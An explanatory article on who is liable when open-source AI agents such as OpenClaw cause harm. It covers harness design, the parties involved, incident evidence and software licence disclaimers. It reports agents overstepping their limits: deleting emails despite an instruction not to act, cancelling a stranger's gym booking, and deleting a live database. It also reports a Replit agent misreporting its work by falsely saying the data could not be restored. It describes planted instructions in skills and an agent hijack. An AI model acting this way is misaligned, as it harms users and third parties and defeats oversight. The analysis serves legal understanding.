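# Liability of open-source agent developers for harm their software causes

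## What an open-source agent is and who stands behind it

An open-source agent is free software that lets an AI model act for the person who runs it, for example by sending email, deleting files, filling in forms or buying things. Anyone may download its code, read it and change it. When an agent's action costs somebody money, liability law decides who bears the loss. With an ordinary product, that could be the buyer, the shop or the manufacturer. An open-source agent involves more people, most of whom have never dealt with one another, and the person who wrote the code often gave it away.

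The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025.

### From an instruction to an action

An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions on a user's behalf. It consists of a language model and a harness. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a web page or delete a file. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) separates the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from everything that turns the model's text into actions.

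freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* gives the example of a user who asks over WhatsApp how much this month's phone bill is. The harness, which runs in the background on the user's computer, sends the model this message along with standing instructions, a list of available skills, the user's preference files and the conversation so far. The model returns either an answer, which ends the run, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with particular values. Here it returns a call to open the phone company's address in the browser. The harness runs the browser, adds the result to the earlier material and sends everything back to the model, which returns the next tool call. After several rounds to log in with the stored password, find the billing page and read the balance, the model returns a sentence with the amount, and the harness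 delivers it to WhatsApp.

The harness, not the model, carries out every click on the phone company's website, so it is the last software on the user's side that could stop one. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, the harness checks the values in a tool call against the tool's schema, a description of the format the tool accepts. This check catches a word where a number belongs, but not a price ten times too high unless somebody has written a limit into the tool. Plug-ins can block a tool call, but an ordinary installation does not require anyone's approval. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, commands run on the user's machine without a prompt, which the developers describe as intentional. By default, a single attempt by the model can last up to 48 hours, so it can continue long after the user has stopped watching.

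Users can write their own rules in an instruction file, but the model reads these as text and may misread them or follow contrary instructions planted in an email or a web page. The sample file in the freeCodeCamp tutorial forbids the agent to delete anything or submit a payment without confirmation. The tutorial treats such rules as hard boundaries, which overstates their reliability. OpenClaw advises operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the possible damage in advance. Switching off a tool in the configuration is a stronger limit than a written rule, because the harness will not run the tool even if the model calls it.

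Grootendorst compared the source code of four open harnesses (Pi, OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw) and concluded that the same model inside each gives four completely different agents, and that the harness arguably influences the output as much as the model does. This is a practitioner's judgement from reading code, not a measurement, but it is still a good reason not to attribute everything an agent does to the model provider.

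### What is open, and what the licence allows

In most open-source agents, the open part is the harness. The model is often closed, meaning that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers, and the harness sends each package of text there. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine. OpenClaw works with both kinds, and All Things Open's *OpenClaw* describes the model as an interchangeable module.

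The difference matters in practice to a claimant. The company behind a hosted model has an account for the user, terms of service and the power to alter or withdraw the model, while a downloaded model can run without its maker ever knowing. OpenClaw is free, but model hosts may charge for the text they process, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. So in a common set-up, the model provider is the only party behind the agent that the user pays.

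OpenClaw's code carries the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the software without paying, registering or asking permission. Copies must keep the copyright notice and the licence text. ClawMongo, for example, is a modified version of OpenClaw that moves the agent's long-term memory into a MongoDB database. A person who installs it runs both code that OpenClaw's developers wrote and code they may never have seen. The licence also contains a warranty disclaimer, which supplies the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability.

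An open-source developer is whoever writes and publishes an agent's code under this sort of free licence, whether a volunteer, a foundation or a company. Within a year, OpenClaw has been run by both a volunteer and a foundation.

### OpenClaw's move to a foundation

Steinberger's project was called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw. It took off in late January 2026, after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. *Agents Unleashed* reports 2 million visitors and millions of installations within a few days, and freeCodeCamp reports 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) within a week. In mid-February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising that a foundation would house the software and that OpenAI would continue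 to support it. Volunteers still managed the project for a time after the boom, according to *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew).

By the summer, OpenClaw had a foundation. OpenClaw's announcement, *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, describes it as an American non-profit under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities and similar organizations. That status governs tax and the use of surplus money but does not determine who is liable for harm. The foundation hired the project's first full-time staff, six engineers and four people in operations. Its largest donor at the time was the University of Michigan, and OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company also gave. OpenClaw's homepage has since added Amazon and Red Hat to the donors. The foundation employs the core team, signs every release, and sells no enterprise edition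 or other paid version.

It is less clear who is in charge. The homepage states that donors do not own, control or direct the project. The announcement, however, says Steinberger is still "making the calls, especially the technical ones", while he leads a team at OpenAI, a major donor, that works on improvements to the shared product. Both statements can be true, since a donor may employ someone without directing his work on the project. But a court asking who chose a particular default setting might well find that a donor's employee did.

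The scale of use is also uncertain. According to the announcement, 4.5 million new "claws" appear every week, but it does not define the term. The homepage links to a *Fast Company* profile of Steinberger that puts the number of systems running the software at half a million. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that interest has fallen since March 2026. By either figure, there are far more users than ten employees could know individually.

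### The parties and what each controls

Eight kinds of party can be involved between the writing of an open-source agent's first line of code and a loss. One is the integrator, a business that builds the agent into its own product or service.

| Party | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | The change it proposes, until the project accepts it | Thousands of outside programmers |
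| Lead developer | Design, default settings, which changes go in | Peter Steinberger |
| Foundation | Releases, staff, documentation, the licence | OpenClaw Foundation |
| Plug-in author | An added tool or skill and the instructions inside it | Anyone who publishes on ClawHub, OpenClaw's plug-in directory |
| Model provider | The model's training and, if it hosts the model, access to it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |
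| Host or integrator | The packaged version, its settings, sometimes the machine | Nvidia (NemoClaw), Microsoft (Scout) |
| User | The task, the passwords and access, the choice of model and plug-ins, supervision | A person or a firm |
| Outside service | Which requests it accepts and on what terms | An airline, a bank, a booking site |

A contributor's share can be tiny. *The Clawtributor* (2026), by Kip, records one accepted change, a few lines of styling code, with tests, that stopped long names from running into the next column of a settings page. Kip is itself an OpenClaw agent, running on a small computer for a man named Ben Welsh, so it may be hard to say who wrote a given line. OpenClaw welcomes contributions made with AI help and steers most new capabilities into plug-ins rather than the core.

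That policy moves considerable risk to people the foundation does not employ. All Things Open reports research that found at least one vulnerability in about 26% of more than 31,000 agent skills. It also criticises ClawHub for having had no way to test skills before publication. The Chinese technology company Tencent has since assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and ClawHub.

Integrators have more control than the developer over what their own customers receive. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with a single command, together with Nvidia's open models and a secure environment to run them in. Microsoft's Scout combines OpenClaw's technology with Microsoft's own security controls. The foundation can publish a corrected version or a warning, but it cannot watch what an agent does after someone downloads it. By default, an installation sends the foundation only a daily version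 check, which the user can turn off.

"User" can also mean a whole organisation. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, added shared sessions, role-based permissions and approval controls for teams, so the employee who types an instruction may not be the administrator who decided what the agent can access. According to Franzen, the new safeguards are not necessarily on by default, so whoever installs the software has to do some of the work of making it safe.

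One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI provides models, gives money to the foundation and employs the lead developer. Microsoft is an integrator that also contributes code. A company's liability depends on which position it was acting in when it did the thing that caused the loss.

### The grounds on which someone can be made to pay

A person who wants compensation needs a legal ground, and for agents three matter most.

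Contract liability is liability for breaking a promise. It requires an agreement between the claimant and the defendant, and the terms of that agreement largely settle what each owes the other. A user has such an agreement with a company that sells model access, and with an airline that sells a ticket. The user usually has only a licence from the open-source developer.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and it does not require an agreement between the parties. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. Most of the argument is about what a careful person in the defendant's position would have done, such as adding a confirmation step or testing a release longer.

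Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Product claims usually require a defect that caused the harm, and a manufacturer who took every precaution may still have to pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies strict liability to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In practice, strict liability and negligence differ less than their definitions suggest. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that US courts judging a defective design often ask whether a better design was available, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careful. They add that software resembles both products, which usually fall under strict liability, and services, which usually fall under negligence.

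Gabison and Xian also recognize that a provider would resist strict liability because it cannot foresee what its users will do with the agent and so cannot quantify the risk. They propose that the law set out clearly who is liable and that provider and user then share the risk by contract. This suits a company with customers, but much less an open-source developer, who negotiates with nobody and seldom knows who has the software.

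The user chose the agent, accepted its licence, gave it access and could have supervised it, and a defendant can raise each of those facts against the user's claim. A stranger, meaning an outsider whom the agent harms, did none of this and has no contract to rely on or be bound by. The stranger may also be able to sue the user.

### Three invented cases

Three cases return throughout. All are invented, and each leaves open which party was at fault.

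In the purchase case, a user tells an agent to buy a flight for at most €420. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for €4,200, which is €3,780 over the limit.

In the deletion case, an agent wipes a freelancer's disk, and the freelancer loses €10,500. Restoring the private photos on the disk costs €1,500, and the client files were worth €9,000.

In the stranger case, an agent working for someone else disrupts a small company's booking system. The company has never installed an agent, and the disruption costs it €6,000.

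The losses total €20,280. If nobody brings a successful claim, the two users bear €14,280 and the small company bears the remaining €6,000.

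## Finding where in the chain the harm arose

A claim for compensation begins with a reconstruction of what the user asked for, what text the model received, which tool calls it returned, which of those the harness ran and what the outside service accepted. The next step is to ask, for each layer, whether a change there would have prevented the loss if everything else had stayed the same. Often several changes would have. This test reduces the number of parties who might be liable, but a court must still decide who ought to have made the change.

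Incidents with user-run agents have five main causes, and many incidents have more than one:

- **Model misjudgement:** the model had the information it needed and still returned a harmful tool call.
- **Harness design or defaults:** the harness lost an instruction, ran a dangerous call without a check or let an outsider in.
- **Malicious add-on:** a plug-in or skill contained hostile code or instructions.
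- **Excess permissions:** the agent had access that its task did not require.
- **Weakness in the outside service:** a website or other system accepted a request it should have refused.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main email inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her post and her explanation of what went wrong. This setup had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a long session with a summary because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Yue wrote that her instruction got lost during this step.

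The agent began deleting Yue's emails. Her screenshot shows a command, labelled "nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept running, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent to stop them. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. Yue did not put a monetary value on the loss.

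TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* attributes the episode to the way models interpret language and says the instruction to confirm was only "one signal among many". That does not fit Yue's own account. If compaction had removed the instruction, the model could not have taken it into account, and the main fault lay in the harness. Its developers could keep standing instructions out of the text that compaction shortens, or make the harness block every delete command until the user approves it.

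The failure of the stop messages is harder to trace. The model may have received them while it was working and disregarded them, or the harness may have held them in a queue until the run ended. The screenshot doesn't show which happened, but a log of what the harness sent to the model could. Yue could also have guarded against the deletion by giving the agent permission only to read email, which is all it needed to make suggestions.

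### Five hundred messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw to send a news digest to his inbox every morning at 5:30. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star.

Boyd blamed the software, which he called "half-baked" and dangerous, and he patched the code himself. Steinberger answered that the tool was not finished and that the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines. He said he had made it for "tech savvy people" who understood the risks. Boyd is a software engineer, so he seems to fit that description. Neither man gave a technical cause, so the fault could lie in the model, the harness or the permissions. Two changes would have contained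 the incident in any of these cases. The user could have set a list of permitted recipients, if the tool offered one, and the harness could have capped the number of messages.

Permissions matter most in combination. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer told Bloomberg that OpenClaw meets all three conditions of what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, the ability to communicate with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction on a web page, collect the user's data and send it away. Removing any one of the three prevents this, but it also removes much of what people want the agent for. In Goldman (2026), *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer describes the same trade-off and adds that most average users are unlikely to understand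 the security problems fully. This weakens Steinberger's reply, because a user who has read the guidelines may still not see what a set of individually harmless permissions allows.

### The gym waitlist

The best-documented harm to an outsider is small. Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda according to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*, asked his agent to book him into a popular class at his Melbourne gym. The agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, discovered that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It reported that it had cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, which moved Bird to third.

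Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The gym's software checked a user's identity before making a reservation or adding a name to a waitlist, but not before a cancellation. The agent could therefore remove the stranger but not put that person back. Bird then had the agent write an email to the software provider about the flaw and approved it before it went out.

The accounts disagree about the order of events. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the cancellation came before Bird asked about the waitlist. In the BBC report carried in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, the question comes first. The order affects Bird's share of the blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to get, but that argument is much weaker if the agent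 had already acted. The time stamps of the agent's requests would show which came first.

On either version, the booking software and the model both failed. The software accepted a cancellation from someone with no right to make it, a flaw that anyone with modest technical skill could have exploited. The model tested that flaw on a real person's reservation when it could simply have told Bird about it. Bird had not given the agent excess permission in the usual sense, because it needed access to his own gym account and the power to cancel other people's bookings was not his to grant or withhold. The only control he could have added was to require approval for each change the agent made.

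The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published advice on 11 August 2026, the day after the story broke. ASD (2026) classifies the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The agency tells individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks, avoid granting them broad access and have a person review and approve their actions, particularly those that may affect others. It tells online services to authenticate their users properly and to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale. The notice gives no advice specifically for the makers of agents, although many users will not have an approval step if they must build it themselves.

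### Hostile add-ons and a flaw in the core

In the incidents so far, nobody meant any harm, but add-ons give a hostile outsider a way in. A skill that a user installs to connect the agent to an application may contain instructions that work against the user. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) relays a warning from the network company Cisco about this risk, which grows with the agent's privileges. According to Krebs on Security (2026), an experiment by the researcher O'Reilly showed how easily an attacker could reach users through the ClawHub directory. Unlike an ordinary phone app, which runs when its owner opens it, an agent chooses when to use a skill and what to combine it with, so the user may never knowingly run the harmful part.

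Whoever wrote a malicious skill is the obvious wrongdoer but often the hardest party to find, so a claimant will look at who distributed the skill and whether anyone examined it first. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes, so the vulnerability figures that All Things Open reported for skills do not measure malice.

The ClawJacked flaw was in OpenClaw's core, running as documented, and not in an add-on (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company Oasis found that any website a user visited could silently take control of an agent running on that user's computer. OpenClaw's team rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix within 24 hours, according to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), which urged users to update to version 2026.2.25 or later. The version number now matters a great deal to a claim, because a user whose agent was hijacked before the fix can complain only about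 the harness, while someone still running the old version months later has to explain why they hadn't updated.

### A commercial agent for contrast

Closed commercial products fail in similar ways. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit ran both the agent and the service that hosted the database, so it could examine its own records. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin knew whom to complain to, and Replit could change the product for every customer at once. OpenClaw's foundation can also publish a fix, but each user decides whether to install it.

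### The incidents by cause

| Incident | What the user asked | Access involved | Harm | Main cause | A change that would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Suggest deletions, wait for approval | Reading and deleting email | Over 200 emails deleted | Harness design; excess permissions | Approval step for deletions, or read-only access |
| Boyd's messages | Unclear; previously a daily digest | iMessage and contacts | Over 500 unwanted messages | Not established | List of permitted recipients, cap on messages |
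| Gym waitlist | Book a class, move up the list if possible | Bird's gym account | A stranger's place on a waitlist | Weakness in the outside service; model misjudgement | Identity check on cancellations, or approval of each change |
| Malicious skills | Use an added skill | Whatever the agent had | Possible theft of data and passwords | Malicious add-on | Examination before publication, narrower access |
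| ClawJacked | Nothing; the user visited a website | Whatever the agent had | Possible takeover of the agent | Harness design | The fix of February 2026 |
| Replit database | Change nothing during a freeze | Live database | Company data, later recovered | Model misjudgement; harness design | Separate test and live databases |

The table gives the most probable cause of each incident based on the published facts, but a court with the logs might assign some incidents different causes. None of the incidents involves a purchase that went over its limit, so the purchase case has no close precedent here. The deletion case has a weak one. *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach*, from the public AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mentions deleted hard drive data but does not identify a victim or give a sum.

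### What the evidence consists of and who has it

The most important record is the session log, which contains each tool call with its values, time and result. The investigator also needs the text sent to the model just before the harmful call, including any summary produced by compaction. After that, the investigator needs the versions of the harness, the model and every plug-in, and then the settings, since a default that the user had switched off cannot have failed. The log should also show what started the run. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that OpenClaw, by default, reads a checklist every 30 minutes and decides whether anything requires action. A harmful action may therefore occur without any recent request.

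When an agent runs on the user's own machine, nearly all of this evidence is stored there. The foundation has the published source code of each release but, by default, no record of what an agent did. The provider of a hosted model may keep the text it received for a limited time. If the user ran an open-weight model locally, no provider has a copy. The outside service may have a record of the requests that reached it, though they may look like any other customer's requests.

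A dispute from February 2026 shows how little evidence may remain of what an agent did. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. A personal attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator had run OpenClaw on a virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no single company had seen everything the agent did. According to Shambaugh's account in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), no activity logs were available beyond the agent's actions on GitHub.

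He had to rely on indirect evidence. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, it had posted faster than a person could have done the research, and its apostrophes were shaped differently from those in the operator's posts. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. These are one victim's estimates, but a common-law civil court could decide a case on such odds because it applies a "more likely than not" standard. Many continental courts require greater certainty.

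Even the 75% figure doesn't settle which layer was responsible. The agent's personality file contained lines such as "Don't stand down". The operator may have written them, which would suggest that the user was responsible. Or the agent may have added them itself, since OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and that would suggest that the harness was partly responsible. An edit history could have shown who wrote the lines, but according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the virtual machine and left the agent's internals "unrecoverable".

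Screenshots of a chat are limited evidence because they show what an agent reported, which may differ from what it did. Bird's agent wrote that it had cancelled a booking as a test, but a model generated that statement, and only the log or the gym's server could confirm it. Someone may also have altered the messages. O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed on the internet and told Krebs on Security that whoever controls such an agent can filter or rewrite the messages its owner sees. Repeating the task can't replace a log, because a model can return different answers to the same text.

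In the purchase case, the log would show whether the text the model received still included the €420 limit and what price the airline's page displayed. If the limit was there and the page displayed the price clearly, the error was the model's. If compaction had dropped the limit, the case resembles Yue's. The user has the log and wants to recover money, so he has a strong reason to preserve it, and a defendant has some reason to ask whether it is complete.

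The freelancer in the deletion case may have no log, because the agent wiped the disk where the harness probably stored it. A backup or the records of a hosted model might supply some of the missing information. In the stranger case, the person the company wants to sue holds the evidence. The company knows what its booking system received and can show whether the system lacked a proper check, but a missing check would weaken its own claim. To learn what the user had asked for, it needs the user's cooperation or a court order before the user updates the software or deletes the machine. Boyd's patches were sensible, but they changed the code that anyone investigating his 500 messages would have wanted to examine.

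### What the reports can and cannot show about frequency

Press reports can establish that a kind of failure occurs, and sometimes how, but they are a poor guide to how often. Yue's emails became news largely because of her job, and a freelancer with the same problem might have told nobody. People with something to sell also have reasons to publicise a dramatic failure. Readers commenting on Schneier (2026), *AI Genie in the Wild*, doubted the gym story partly because its source worked in the AI business. Bird has since deleted his blog post about it and declined to speak to the BBC. The gym remains unnamed, and its software provider told the Australian broadcaster ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. The story is technically plausible, but it rests on Bird's account and his agent's messages.

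Incident databases have the same problems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which covers Yue's inbox, relies on one press report, and its editors created the entry almost four months after the event. Its title describes the agent as trying to delete emails, while TechBriefly reports that more than 200 were deleted. For the gym incident, the database's *Andrew Bird* lists both Anthropic and Steinberger as developers. That label is for searching, so a claimant should not present it as a finding about fault.

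The OECD's monitor collects news automatically and uses AI to write the summaries, so a count of its entries measures machine-sorted news coverage. The entry that mentions the hard drive combines deleted emails, malicious skills and ClawJacked into a single incident. It also treats the ClawJacked flaw as having led to actual scams, although The Hacker News described only what an attacker could have done.

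A rate also requires a denominator, and the published figures for OpenClaw's use vary too widely to supply one. Controlled tests do supply one. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute logged 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. But testers choose scenarios to provoke failures, so that figure does not measure the risk an ordinary user faces when booking a flight or tidying an inbox. None of these numbers is enough for an insurer to set a premium or for a legislator to conclude that agents are dangerous or safe.

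## What the warranty disclaimer excludes

In March 2026 an OpenClaw user asked Steinberger for a refund after spending more than eight hours setting up the agent to work on confidential board documents, and more hours correcting wrong figures, invented data and faulty calculations. The user had paid nothing for OpenClaw. Steinberger posted the request on X and offered a full refund. "I felt generous," he wrote. "Rounded up to zero." According to Claw Times, which relays a Business Insider report, a commenter objected that many legal systems provide remedies for damages and that the request was "not as silly as it sounds". Steinberger replied by citing the licence.

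Another commenter suspected that the user's own agent had written the email, and Steinberger thought this very likely, so the request may not have been a serious claim. But his joke addresses only the refund. The user had asked for a refund of tokens, the units of text by which model hosts usually bill, so any money had probably gone to a model host. Damages, unlike a refund, compensate for a loss, and people can lose a great deal by using free software. Whether Steinberger owed anything for the wasted hours depends on the warranty disclaimer and on how much of it a court would enforce.

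### The wording of three licences

The disclaimer in the MIT licence has two sentences. The first provides the software "as is", without any express or implied warranty. A warranty is a promise about quality, and an implied warranty is one that the law adds to a contract. The second excludes the authors' and copyright holders' liability for any claim connected with the software, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract, including negligence.

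Mitchell (2016), a licensing lawyer, explains in *The MIT License, Line by Line* that the drafters mentioned tort in the liability sentence because courts sometimes read an exclusion that omits it as covering only contract claims. Mitchell compares the sentence to the liability cap in a commercial software contract, which is often a multiple of the past year's fees. In an open-source licence the cap is zero. Without the liability sentence, a user could not sue over the agent's mediocre performance but could still sue its developer for carelessly writing a delete command.

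Section 7 of the Apache License 2.0, also a permissive licence, covers warranties and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether the software is suitable. Section 8 covers liability, and expressly excludes it for negligence and for losses such as work stoppage and computer failure. Both sections make an exception where applicable law requires one, and section 8 gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as an example.

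Section 15 of version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3) excludes all warranties "to the extent permitted by applicable law" and leaves the user to pay for any repair. Section 16 excludes liability for damages, including lost or inaccurate data, unless the law requires otherwise. Under section 17, a court that cannot enforce these terms as written should apply the local law closest to "an absolute waiver of all civil liability", unless someone supplied a warranty with the copy for a fee.

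| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | GPLv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the liability clause protects | Authors and copyright holders | Contributors | Copyright holders and anyone who lawfully modifies or passes on the program |
| Negligence | Covered by the word "tort" | Named | Covered by the general exclusion of damages |
| Lost data | Not named | Not named, but "computer failure or malfunction" is | Named |
| Exception for mandatory law | None in the text | Yes, with gross negligence as an example | Yes, with a fallback instruction to courts |

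OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, whose disclaimer protects only authors and copyright holders, a narrower group than GPLv3 protects. Outside programmers are covered because, as Mitchell points out, they keep the copyright in what they add. The foundation can rely on the disclaimer for code its employees wrote, because US law normally gives an employer the copyright in such work. An integrator that only repackages the code is neither an author nor a copyright holder, so it needs its own terms. The harness's licence does not protect the model provider, which relies on its own terms of service.

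The MIT text lacks the words "to the extent permitted by law", but mandatory law still overrides its disclaimer. Drafters add these words hoping that a court will enforce the lawful part of a clause instead of striking out the whole clause. None of the three licences chooses a governing law, so a court must first work out which country's law applies.

### Whether the user agreed to it

Lawyers have long debated whether a public licence is a contract or a one-sided permission with conditions attached. Mitchell describes the debate as large and mostly theoretical, but it affects users' claims. A user who denies having accepted the licence has no contractual warranty to enforce, but has a stronger negligence claim because, without a contract, the developer has no agreement in which the user gave up that claim.

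American decisions support both sides. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California let a software company sue for breach of the GPL as a contract. But the defendant had built the program into its own product and distributed it, which shows acceptance much more clearly than running a program at home. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold people to the terms of a free download because they could have reached the download button without seeing the terms further down the page. That case concerned an arbitration clause, but someone who installed an agent with one command and never opened the licence file could raise the same objection.

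GPLv3 makes it harder to prove that an ordinary user accepted the licence. Section 9 lets anyone receive and run the program without accepting the licence, and treats only modifying or distributing the program as acceptance. A developer who relies on section 16 against someone who only ran the agent has to explain how that person agreed to it. The MIT licence has no such provision. It requires copies to include the licence text, which should bring the disclaimer to each new user, but Mitchell reports that compliance is breaking down, especially among web developers.

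A developer can easily reduce the doubt by displaying the terms during installation and requiring the user to confirm them. This would also record who accepted them, which matters when an administrator installs the agent and other employees use it.

### American law on free software and gross negligence

A version of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute, governs sales of goods in nearly every US state. Under section 2-314, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. Under section 2-315, a seller who knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose goods for a particular purpose implicitly promises that they will serve that purpose.

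Section 2-316 lets a seller exclude these promises. According to the Maine Legislature's *Exclusion or modification of warranties*, a written exclusion of the promise of ordinary fitness must mention "merchantability" and be conspicuous. The MIT licence mentions merchantability, and many projects print the disclaimer in capitals to make it conspicuous. Mitchell calls the belief that capitals are enough a delusion and notes that most people agree capitals discourage reading. A seller can also use expressions such as "as is" if they make plain that there is no implied warranty.

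The section, as reproduced on OMB.report, also removes the implied warranty for defects that an examination "ought in the circumstances to have revealed", if the buyer examined the goods fully or refused to. Anyone can examine OpenClaw's source code, so a software company that builds on it might lose a complaint about an obvious flaw. But a court could hardly expect a freelancer to discover from the code what compaction does to an instruction.

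The UCC's implied warranties may not apply to a free download, because the UCC defines a sale as the passing of title for a price, and OpenClaw has no price. Some courts might apply the rules by analogy, but the more natural reading is that the developer made no implied warranty for the "as is" sentence to exclude. An integrator that charges for a packaged agent is much more exposed. If its advertising makes a specific promise, such as that the agent always asks before it pays, a general disclaimer may not cancel that promise.

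The liability sentence protects the developer more, because a negligence claim does not require a sale. Mitchell explains that American courts read such exclusions narrowly and against the party they protect, and sometimes refuse to enforce them against consumers when the wording seems hard to find. Courts in most states also refuse to let them excuse intentional harm or gross negligence, an extreme lack of care often close to indifference. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court let a claim proceed against a fire-alarm monitoring company despite an exclusion in its contract, because a jury could find that the company's dispatcher had been grossly negligent in ignoring alarm signals.

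Few of OpenClaw's known failures look that bad. The team fixed the ClawJacked flaw within 24 hours, which is strong evidence against indifference. A claimant would have a better argument if the developers had known for months that compaction could remove an instruction not to delete anything and hadn't fixed it or warned anyone. The default that runs commands without a prompt is harder to classify. A claimant could point out that the developers chose it deliberately, but they also documented it, which helps their defense.

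### European limits on the clause

The EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 covers standard terms between a business and a consumer. A term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that inappropriately exclude a consumer's rights when the business performs badly. A disclaimer of all liability seems to fit that description, but a volunteer who publishes code in his spare time is not a business, and the freelancer in the deletion case may not count as a consumer when using the agent for client work.

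The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) gives consumers a right to digital content that works as agreed and as they can reasonably expect, and a trader cannot remove this right by contract. But the directive exempts free and open-source software if the consumer pays no price and the trader uses any personal data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. OpenClaw's daily version check probably fits within the exemption, but a company that offered a free agent and used its customers' conversations for advertising would fall outside it. Even where the directive applies, it provides only for repair, a lower price or ending the contract, and leaves damages to national law.

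German rules on standard terms apply to anyone who uses the same terms for many contracts, including volunteers. Under section 309 of the German Civil Code, such terms cannot exclude liability for damage caused by gross negligence, or for negligent injury to life, body or health. The liability sentence in the MIT License excludes both. German courts generally do not narrow an excessive clause to what would have been lawful, and they tend to reject the phrase "to the extent permitted by law" in consumer terms because the reader cannot tell how much of the exclusion still applies. The fallback in section 17 of GPLv3 would probably fail for similar reasons.

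A developer whose disclaimer is void may still be protected under German law. The ordinary statute replaces a void standard term, and German lawyers commonly treat the free supply of open-source software as a gift. Section 521 of the Civil Code makes a donor liable only for intent and gross negligence. In 1984, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this limit to tort claims as well, in a case about potato pulp that a company had given a farmer as cattle feed. A German court could therefore strike out the disclaimer and still dismiss a claim for ordinary negligence. For defects in the gift itself, section 524 generally makes the donor liable only for fraudulent concealment.

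Under both German and American law, a user who received the agent free will usually have to prove gross negligence, though in America this holds only if the court accepts that the user agreed to the licence. The German rule applies regardless of what the licence file contained or whether anyone read it, but only if the software was a gift. A court might rule differently if the supplier earned money from the user in some other way.

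### The ban on exclusion in EU product liability

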